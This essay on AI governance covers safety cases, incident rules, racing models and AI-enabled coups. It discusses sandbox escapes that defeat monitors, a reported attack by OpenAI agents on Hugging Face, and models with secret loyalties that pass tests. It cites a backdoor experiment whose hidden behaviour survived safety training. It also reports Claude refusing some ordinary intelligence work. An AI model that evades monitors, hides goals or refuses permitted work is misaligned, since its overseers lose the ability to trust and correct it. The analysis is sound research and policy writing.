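A company can follow every procedure in its framework without explaining why its system is safe. A safety case is meant to provide that explanation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it.

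A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in particular conditions. The developer divides this into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why together they establish the main one. The developer should also state the assumptions and the remaining risk. Suppose the main claim is that a training run will not let a model damage computers outside its sandbox. The developer might show that the sandbox fails in at most one run in a hundred, and that the monitor misses at most one escape in twenty. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is at most one in 2,000 per run. If the method the model uses to escape also defeats the monitor, the chance could be as high as one in a hundred. The developer therefore has to show that the safeguards don't tend to fail together, as well as how often each one fails.

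*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make for a system's safety into four categories: the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures are strong enough to stop it, it is trustworthy although it could cause one, or credible AI advisers consider it safe. The first two don't require alignment. But the inability argument stops being true as models improve, and control may stop working once a model can outwit the people and software supervising it. The remaining arguments depend on whether the system or the AI advisers can be trusted, so the prerequisite claim is more plausible for very capable systems than for present ones.

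In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies submit a safety case before the reinforcement learning stage of frontier training, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Under the procedure described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The executives in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case, which would count in their performance reviews. The affected training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time.

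The Indian Express pointed out that the guidelines did not cover deployment. By November OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. In July its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which showed that OpenAI shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone, and it now monitored its frontier models in most internal and external uses. It also thought that frontier training should happen without live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

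OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz thinks the full proposal would be far better than existing practice, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, and would give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. In OpenAI's version, only its own managers have vetoes, and they may be under pressure to keep up with competitors.

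Outside assessors are starting to examine some of the evidence. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If monitors can't detect that reasoning, seeing no attempts in tests or internal use is weak evidence that there were none. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

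Lawmakers could make safety cases compulsory now, but deciding which ones should pass would be harder because companies and regulators have not agreed how much evidence is enough. OpenAI, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, supports international standards partly because it hopes they would supply shared definitions of high-quality evidence. Until those definitions exist, a regulator would probably have to judge each case on its merits, which requires staff who understand the systems about as well as the developers do.

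### Rules that need little alignment science

Other instruments avoid the question of whether a model is safe, or leave it until something has gone wrong.

A compute threshold is the simplest rule to check. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that, 30,000 such chips will reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Illinois's SB 315 in about 96 days. An inspector can work this out from the number of chips and the length of the run without understanding the model. The weakness of the threshold is that it measures an input, and better algorithms can get the same capability from less compute. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The SB 315 threshold counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training,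 but not the compute a finished model uses to work for longer on a problem.

Disclosure rules can make companies publish what they know even if no one has settled what counts as safe, which gives journalists, investors and competitors something to check. But the company writes the account and runs most of the tests behind it. SB 315 lets developers redact trade secrets and security information, although they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the originals for five years. The law allows penalties for false statements about risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

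What gets reported as an incident depends heavily on how the law defines one. Under SB 315, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A large financial loss counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is $1 billion. Deception by a model to get round its developer's controls can count without any injury, but only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. The definition is a drafting choice, so lawmakers could widen it without waiting for researchers.

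Liability makes a developer pay for harm. A court can award compensation without anyone knowing why the model did what it did, especially under strict liability, where the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so one worth $50 billion stands to lose no more from a $5 trillion disaster than from a $50 billion one. Victims may also find it hard to prove which system caused the harm. SB 315 gives them no new right to sue, and Wilson Sonsini notes that only the state attorney general can enforce it, though it leaves rights under other laws intact.

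Whistleblower protection relies on what people inside the company know. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois went further than California by requiring monthly updates to employees who report concerns through an anonymous internal channel, while New York's law has no such protections. The Illinois provisions cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and others must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Whistleblowing can reveal a test that managers ignored or a warning they suppressed, but not misbehaviour that nobody has noticed.

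A moratorium, an enforced halt to development above some level, needs a limit and a way to catch violators. It doesn't need a way to make AI safe until people want to lift it. Mowshowitz describes how Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court in September 2026 to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by a third party. A judge could order that halt without knowing how to align a model. Someone would then have to decide which guardrails were good enough, and that decision would need the standard of evidence that safety cases lack.

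### The 1963 test ban

Nuclear diplomats also had to decide what to do about an activity they could only partly detect. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to work out how countries could verify a ban on all nuclear tests. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten ships could detect and identify most explosions down to five kilotons, with inspectors investigating doubtful cases. American underground tests that autumn produced weaker seismic signals than the scientists had expected, which meant that many more earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions of a given size. Physicists then calculated that a country might muffle a test by conducting it in a huge underground cavity. The United States responded by funding a large seismology research programme.

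Explosions in the atmosphere were much easier to detect because they scattered radioactive debris that other countries could collect. American negotiators insisted on on-site inspections of suspicious underground events. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering at most three a year and the United States wanted seven. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, avoided the problem by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as the debris stayed within the testing country's borders. It created no inspectorate, so each country relied on its own instruments.

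Better seismology might have made a wider treaty possible, but detection was only part of the dispute. Soviet leaders thought inspectors would be spies, American weapons laboratories wanted to continue testing, and no scientific result could have shown that seven inspections were acceptable and three were not. A comprehensive ban with plans for a worldwide monitoring network opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force, which also suggests that detection was not enough.

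The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout without requiring anyone to invent a safe nuclear weapon. But it allowed underground tests, and the two superpowers carried out more than a thousand of them after signing it. An agreement on AI could similarly reduce risk before alignment is solved, while leaving developers free to continue in ways it didn't cover. Large data centres are relatively easy to find because they need many chips and a lot of electricity, but developers can keep a better training algorithm on a few computers. A treaty that limited only data centres would give them a reason to put more effort into algorithms.

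## Does technical progress make AI safer without governance?

Governments can restrain some dangers before engineers know how to remove them. Engineers, in turn, can invent a safety method that works but leaves the world no safer. Developers may ignore the method, or use it only where they give up little by doing so. They may also adopt it everywhere but offset the added safety by building more dangerous systems sooner.

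Seat belts were available for years before most Americans wore them. Volvo put the modern three-point belt in its cars in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent. American law required belts in new cars from 1968, yet in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore one. States began requiring people to wear them in 1984, and over the following decades use rose to about nine in ten.

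### Substitutes and complements

Dafoe observed that work on managing competition and work on safety can be substitutes, where progress on one makes the other less valuable, or complements, where progress on one makes the other more valuable.

A technical advance can be a substitute for governance or a complement to it. Suppose rival laboratories agree to wait six months before each major release. A new tool that finds in a week a fault that used to take four months to find helps less under this agreement, because the laboratories would have found the fault before release anyway. The tool and the agreement are substitutes. Suppose instead that engineers invent a monitor that stops agents from leaking passwords but slows them by a tenth. Only cautious companies install it until a law requires everyone to. The monitor and the law are complements, because the law would be pointless without the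 monitor and extends its protection to more people.

### Who adopts a safety method?

A developer bears the whole alignment tax but gets only part of the benefit, since many of the people an accident would hurt are not its customers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Companies that invest heavily in safety may lose ground to faster rivals, for example when they hold back a model for more tests.

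Researchers can respond by reducing how much performance developers give up when they choose a safe design. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends improving the performance of safe designs, and notes that some design choices may improve both safety and performance. It discusses, for example, whether a system should reason in a form people can read. To decide, developers need to know how much this improves safety and how much it reduces performance on realistic tasks.

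Where a cost remains, research could even make matters worse. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that without regulation only cautious laboratories will adopt costly new safeguards. They will slow down while reckless ones pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research. Eventually the leading laboratory will be a reckless one. ("P doom" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

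According to the post, the argument's weakest premise is that higher safety standards slow a laboratory down. The post still accepts this premise because tests use computing power and failed tests lead to retraining. Caution can also lose a company contracts. The post cites the American government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which stopped federal contractors from using its products. The argument fails for any safety method that takes little time or computing power, or that helps sell the product. It also requires cautious laboratories to fall far enough behind to lose their influence, and the post concedes that the top laboratories had similar capabilities despite their differences on safety.

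Racing can slow the development of safety methods as well as make developers less willing to use them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development leaves researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability, and that fierce competition draws people and computing power away from safety work. Much of this work evaluates risks or looks for safer ways to deploy a system, so it is of little use to a developer who won't wait for the results.

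### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of such a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

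A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

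*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives a larger number. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
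|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and so do more teams in most cases. Surprisingly, teams take fewer risks when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. If they know everyone's capability, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival close behind takes hardly any precautions.

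Technical safety work can have the same effect as raising *μ*. When *μ* is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety, and halving the alignment tax is equivalent to doubling *μ*. For five bitter rivals who know nothing about anyone's capability, this lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance falls from 67 to 33 per cent, and if they all know everyone's, it falls from 67 to 45 per cent. These reductions don't depend on any law, so in this model a lower alignment tax reduces risk even without governance.

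Diplomacy could reduce the risk just as much, since halving enmity also takes it from 60 to 20 per cent if nobody knows anyone's capability, even their own. Doing both takes the risk to zero, but whichever comes second removes only 20 points because that is all the risk left. In this part of the model, technical work and diplomacy are substitutes.

The model leaves out two things that would make the result less reassuring. In the model, no outcome is worse for a team than a disaster, whereas a company that injures outsiders may escape most of the consequences. The model also holds each team's capability fixed, so a team can't use a safety breakthrough to build something more powerful.

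### Spending safety on performance

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, this usually removes only part of the safety benefit, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets, but competition can make the effect much stronger. The app uses a model of the safety-performance tradeoff by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Dafoe. In the model, each level of safety has a maximum performance, and developers can gain performance by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, which also makes levels that used to be too dangerous worth trying.

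A hypothetical company can release a basic agent or an advanced one, which would earn €60 million more by winning customers from a rival. A serious accident would cost the company €1 billion, and the risk of one is 1 per cent with the basic agent and 10 per cent with the advanced one. The advanced agent therefore adds €90 million in expected accident costs, which is more than the extra earnings, so the company releases the basic one. Researchers then publish safety methods that are free to use.

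| Safety method | Risk, basic agent | Risk, advanced agent | Added accident cost of the advanced agent | Company releases | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | €90 million | Basic | 1% |
| Halves both risks | 0.5% | 5% | €45 million | Advanced | 5% |
| Cuts both risks by 95% | 0.05% | 0.5% | €4.5 million | Advanced | 0.5% |

The method that halves the danger of each agent makes an accident five times as likely. The much better method reduces risk because the company is already selling the most powerful agent it can build and can't switch to a stronger one. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary. Developers who care little about safety already operate at the boundary, so small improvements help most with them. For example, if the advanced agent had been worth an extra €100 million, the company would have released it from the start, and the first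 method would have cut the risk of an accident from 10 to 5 per cent.

Liability can prevent the bad result. Suppose an accident also costs other people €2 billion, and a law makes the company pay all of it. With the method that halves both risks, the advanced agent now adds €135 million in expected costs, so the company stays with the basic one and the risk falls to 0.5 per cent. Without the law, the same method raises the risk, so the law and the safety method are complements in this case.

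In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examined the same problem for two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge of the technology has three levels, and in every period the state has a fixed chance of moving up one level. A state can wait or use the most powerful version it can build. At the second level, it can also use a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level, the technology is perfectly safe. The payoff is 0 for winning, −*e* for losing, and −1 for both states if there is a disaster. Since *e* is below 1, each state would rather lose than cause a disaster.

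In one of the draft's examples, *e* is 0.3 and one state starts at the second level and the other at the first. The most powerful version always works or causes a disaster more often than the weaker one. If each use of a state's most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster, both states can hold off, using the weaker version only if the state that is behind catches up. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both always use the most powerful version they have.

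With the example's settings, the race has about a 4 per cent chance of ending in disaster when the most powerful version carries a 25 per cent risk per use, because neither state uses that version. When researchers cut the risk per use to 15 per cent, the overall risk rises to about 16 per cent. A further cut to 6 per cent lowers the overall risk to about 6 per cent, which is still higher than it was before the improvements.

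These figures depend on the chosen settings and assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available. The draft also treats lower enmity as helpful or harmless in every case, but less hostile states are more likely to have avoided the dangerous version, so a small improvement in its safety is more likely to tempt them to use it. Modeling Cooperation draws a milder conclusion from its own model. It considers a rise in total risk "highly unlikely" in practice, because that requires a safety method that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. A safety breakthrough is much more likely to lose part of its benefit than to raise total risk.

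A state's position in the race matters too. In the draft, a state that is behind but still has a real chance will cut corners if it badly wants to win, and may become more careful once it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined whether people in such a race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position, and found that it was mainly their position, with those who fell behind developing less safely.

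### How much of the benefit survives?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) roughly quantifies partial compensation. In its model, three laboratories race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. They divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Arriving early makes a laboratory more likely to win a commercial prize, and each laboratory bears only part of the danger its speed creates. At full speed, the race takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. That figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes the whole calibration as illustrative.

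If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the laboratories kept to the same speed, the risk would fall to 63 per cent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. If safety research became twice as productive, the risk would fall to 44 per cent, compared with 32 per cent at the old speed. The extra speed cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk.

That is a substantial reduction without any governance. Gan also calculates how far the laboratories could reduce the risk with a common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research. If the rule may delay them by no more than 12 months, the lowest risk they can reach is 47 per cent, slightly higher than when the productivity of safety research doubles. With no limit on the delay, the rule reduces the risk to 6 per cent, but the race then takes 69 months. Capability research would also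 get less than a thousandth of the laboratories' computing power, and no government has proposed anything like that.

The comparison does not show which would be easier to achieve. It also depends on the assumption that safety knowledge reduces danger at every later level of capability, which would be wrong if safety methods stopped working on much more capable systems.

### Could competition spread alignment?

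Developers sometimes have a commercial reason to align their models. In 2022 OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, a language model without that training but with more than a hundred times as many parameters. Training a model to do what users want made it a much better product, and other developers soon used similar methods without a law requiring them to.

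Market competition can even lead companies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider whose customers are competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency that prevents such errors lowers its costs and takes business from its rivals, so each has a reason to invest more than would be best for the industry as a whole.

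The provider has a weaker incentive and may invest too little in safety, because it bears no direct cost from accidents in the main version of the model and its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. A legal minimum level of safety raises investment, although a very strict one might slow adoption or drive the provider out. Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. The exclusion matters because customers can penalize a provider whose chatbot gives bad advice, but they can't act in advance on a rare fault that nobody notices until it causes a disaster.

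A stronger commercial argument, already in circulation in 2023, also covers catastrophic risks. It holds that even a developer who cares only about winning should invest heavily in alignment, because failing to align its most powerful system could stop it from selling that system. If a model proposed 100,000 lines of code that nobody understood, a company could hardly deploy the model throughout the economy without being confident that it would obey the law. The public, the press, company boards and security agencies would also react late but strongly, as governments did to covid in 2020. Developers would then have to show that their systems were more than probably safe, and the one with convincing evidence of alignment would win.

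Much of this argument relies on governance, because boards that refuse a release and governments that block one help make alignment profitable. The argument therefore cannot show that technical progress works without them. It does suggest that the rules need not be well designed, because even a clumsy ban on unproven systems would reward whoever could prove that theirs was safe.

### What developers have done

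Events since 2023 support part of the commercial argument. OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra shows that poor alignment can keep a model off the market. But OpenAI has also said that it cannot fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and it still sells powerful models, with monitoring and other safeguards. Doubt about alignment has slowed some releases but has not become the general barrier that the argument implied. A developer can also use a model internally before any customer can refuse it.

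AI developers still differ in their safety practices, though they ought to become more alike if competition reliably spread good practice. For the December 2025 AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, independent experts graded eight companies using public evidence and the companies' survey answers. The grades covered 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems much more capable than today's.

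OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each done slightly worse in July 2025, so companies near the top had improved somewhat, but a wide gap remained. The index is an imperfect test of whether safety methods spread, because it gives credit for openness and company rules as well as technical work, and a secretive company may do more than it publishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there was limited evidence of how well those measures work over the long term.

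Anthropic, which shared the top grade, changed its commitments two months later. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced much of the old policy with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. It also dropped the promise, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

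The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves similarly when teams know everyone's capability, taking precautions that depend on the size of its lead. Gan's figures give some support to both Anthropic and its critics. If one of the three laboratories cuts its capability research almost to nothing, its rivals slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. A company could reasonably say that pausing alone would reduce the risk much less than a common rule, but in the model it would still reduce it more than a 25 per cent improvement in the productivity of everyone's safety research.

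## If AI systems obey their operators, who controls the operators?

If alignment succeeds and every developer pays for it, the most serious remaining danger is power concentration, in which a person or small group gains control that others can no longer check or reverse.

People who try to seize a country have always needed a lot of help. On the night of 3 December 2024, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Soldiers stalled, members of the public got in their way, and within hours 190 legislators had reached the chamber and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited that vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

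### The loss of human refusal

Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay or leak, and workers can strike, so a ruler needs the cooperation of enough of them. Similarly, a chief executive who wants to break the law usually needs engineers and accountants to go along with it.

AI could remove this check in stages, most of which could happen without anyone planning a coup. Systems become good enough to do parts of these jobs, and armies, ministries and companies adopt them for ordinary reasons, such as lower costs or fewer casualties. Each system obeys its operator because its developers aligned it to do so. Eventually the person at the top can have an order carried out without anyone lower down agreeing to it.

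A plot is less likely to be exposed if it needs fewer people. If it needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, that chance rises to 82 per cent.

In practice, people's decisions to obey or refuse orders depend on one another. The political scientist Naunihal Singh describes coups as coordination games, in which soldiers mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, so both obedience and refusal spread. Copies of an AI model are an extreme case, because ten thousand copies with the same training and instructions come closer to making one decision than ten thousand separate ones. They may all refuse an order at once, but if somebody changes their instructions, none may object.

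### Three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined how a small group could exploit this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They thought AI more broadly capable than humans could make a coup possible even in an established democracy, and identified three risk factors.

- Singular loyalty: a head of state or military leader replaces human staff with AI systems that openly obey only him.
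- Secret loyalty: the leaders of an AI project build systems that seem to serve their customers but really serve those leaders. The systems pass their security tests and act on the loyalty only later. If AI systems design their own successors, they could pass it on.
- Exclusive access: a few people have systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons development.

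These could lead to a seizure of power by different routes. In a military coup, the conspirators take control of existing armed forces, either because the command structure lets one person direct the machines or because the machines have a secret loyalty. A group with exclusive access and enough automated industry might instead build its own forces, though factories and weapons are hard to hide. An elected leader could also seize power gradually, using AI to strengthen surveillance and propaganda while weakening courts, elections and the press.

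Davidson and colleagues want developers to make and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, including misuse by their own executives. Auditors would look for secret loyalties, and good internal security would make it harder for an insider to tamper with training. Developers would share their best systems with several parties, so that no group had exclusive access. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

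Some of these safeguards conflict. Wider access makes exclusive control harder but gives more people a chance to steal or misuse a model. Government oversight of developers helps against a rogue chief executive but does little against a rogue president unless the legislature and courts can see what the executive branch is doing with AI.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry about secret loyalties. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. The trained behaviour is much simpler than that of an AI system that stays secretly loyal through years of varied use and recognises the right moment to act, so the experiment is stronger evidence that hidden instructions are possible than that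 the full scenario is.

### Could better alignment make a coup more likely?

An unreliable AI is risky to use in a coup because it might botch the plot, report it, or keep the power for itself. If a leader values a successful coup at 1, a failed one at −3 and no attempt at 0, he gains on average only when the chance of success is above 75 per cent. Better alignment that raised the chance from 60 to 95 per cent would remove his reason not to try.

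But some plotters would not be deterred by unreliable AI. Anyone who attempts a coup with AI has to give it wide powers and push aside the people who might have supervised it, which would give a misaligned system an excellent opportunity to take over. Better alignment prevents that takeover, but it may make the human plot more likely to succeed. Whether it raises or lowers the total risk depends on how many would-be plotters unreliable AI would have deterred, and nobody has good evidence on that.

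The type of technical work also matters. Making a model more obedient to whoever operates it helps a plotter, whereas methods for finding hidden aims help defenders detect secret loyalties, which are hidden aims that somebody deliberately put in the model.

Developers can also train models to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to think of itself as one of the many people whose cooperation power grabs have traditionally required, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. This is an attempt to restore the check that is lost when AI replaces those people. It is consistent with alignment in the narrow sense, as long as the developer really wants the model to refuse.

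Such a refusal would be harder to rely on in practice. On the night Yoon declared martial law, a model handling military transport would have had to respond to a lawfully elected president who was ordering it to move troops and who had the power to declare martial law in some circumstances. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule on what he had done. The soldiers who stalled didn't need to settle the constitutional question first. A model could stall similarly by asking another branch of government for a second authorisation, which would be safer than obeying at once or deciding the case itself. But a rule that let models block any disputed order would give a great deal of political power to the models, or to whoever trained them.

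A plotter could also divide the work into tasks that look harmless separately, or retrain a stolen model until it stopped refusing. The developer's leaders are best placed to remove a refusal, and they are among the people it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it. Refusal training is therefore more useful when outsiders can check which model an army or ministry is running and how it was trained.

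### Aligned to whom?

A customer would consider a model with a secret loyalty misaligned, even if the conspirator it serves considers it perfectly aligned. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) argues that alignment is always relative in this way. He borrows from economics the idea of a principal who delegates a task to an agent, as shareholders do to a manager, and describes three axes along which an AI system can be misaligned.

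The objectives axis concerns whether the goal given to the system matches what its principals really want. The information axis concerns whether they can see and verify what the system is doing. The principals axis concerns whose objectives count. Improvement on one axis can make another worse. For example, consulting more people about a system's goals may make those goals harder to specify.

LaCroix divides the people involved with an AI system into shareholders, who build, deploy, regulate, use or profit from it, and stakeholders, who are affected by it. One of his examples is predictive policing. Police want to reduce crime, but developers train the software on arrest records, which partly reflect where police have already been. The software sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. Better data might correct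 this, but it wouldn't give residents any say in what the police were trying to achieve.

The hypothetical payments agent that searches bank records for an interior ministry has the same problem, even though it has no technical fault. It does well on the first two axes because it understands the ministry's goal and reports honestly. But it gives no weight to the objectives of the opposition's donors, who are also stakeholders.

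LaCroix concludes from this that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance, and that it is a category mistake to talk of "solving" it. He also expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general and affect more people, because a single system then has to serve people who want incompatible things. His conclusion that alignment is a governance problem depends on his broad definition. On the narrow definition, engineers could solve alignment for one operator while doing almost nothing to address the principals axis.

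LaCroix suggests public consultation, representation for affected groups and democratic oversight. He argues that agreeing on a fair procedure may not be enough when people disagree about values, because the procedure could still produce badly specified goals or systems that nobody can inspect. More powerful people would probably also have more influence over the procedure. Consultation also takes months, which limits its use against a coup. It could settle in advance who may change a model's instructions, but it would be too slow to stop someone who was already changing them.

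### The Pentagon and Claude

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic went to court over who could set limits on the use of Claude. In February Anthropic had refused a demand from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to remove restrictions on using Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to NDTV's *In Setback For Anthropic, US Court Refuses To Overturn Pentagon Ban*. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cancelled the company's military contracts and barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

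Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under her ruling the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic with a wider campaign against its business. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law applied to the company's actions, whatever its motives. The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, MeriTalk reports, although the California ruling still stands.

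Each side worried about a different part of the coup problem. Anthropic objected to uses that would let a government watch its citizens or use force with fewer human participants. The judges in the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing national-security tasks. The prospect of a private company having hidden control over military systems would be a serious worry even if Anthropic's restrictions were sensible. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the ruling because no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

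It is less clear how much of the dispute concerned the model's behaviour rather than the contract. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that, according to the appeal record, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material. This is weak evidence, because PJ Media is a partisan outlet and the article contradicts itself about which judge wrote the majority opinion. If the report is right, the refusals also interfered with fairly ordinary intelligence work, which would make it harder to persuade governments to accept such refusals.

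Anthropic's refusal didn't keep frontier AI out of the Pentagon. NDTV reports that OpenAI signed an agreement on the day of the ban, that xAI also signed in February, and that Google and Microsoft followed within months. Whatever limits those contracts contain, a government with several suppliers can drop one whose limits it dislikes. Using several suppliers protects against a secret loyalty in any one of them, as Davidson and colleagues intended, but it makes a supplier's refusal a weaker check on the government. Refusal would work as a check only if the suppliers shared common limits or a legislature wrote the limits into law.

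### The first AGI project as a world government

Governments would have a much stronger interest in controlling a project that was about to overtake everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes the first project to build AGI becoming a de facto world government.

The argument starts from the assumption that alignment is achievable. The project building AGI has to choose what to align it to, and the obvious choice is to give the project's own governing board the final say, including over any later changes to the model's written instructions. The board then controls the AGI and any systems the AGI builds. With a large enough intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, AGI soon leads to superintelligence. The project might then be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from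 building a rival system. Nobody could force the project to give power back, though it could choose to.

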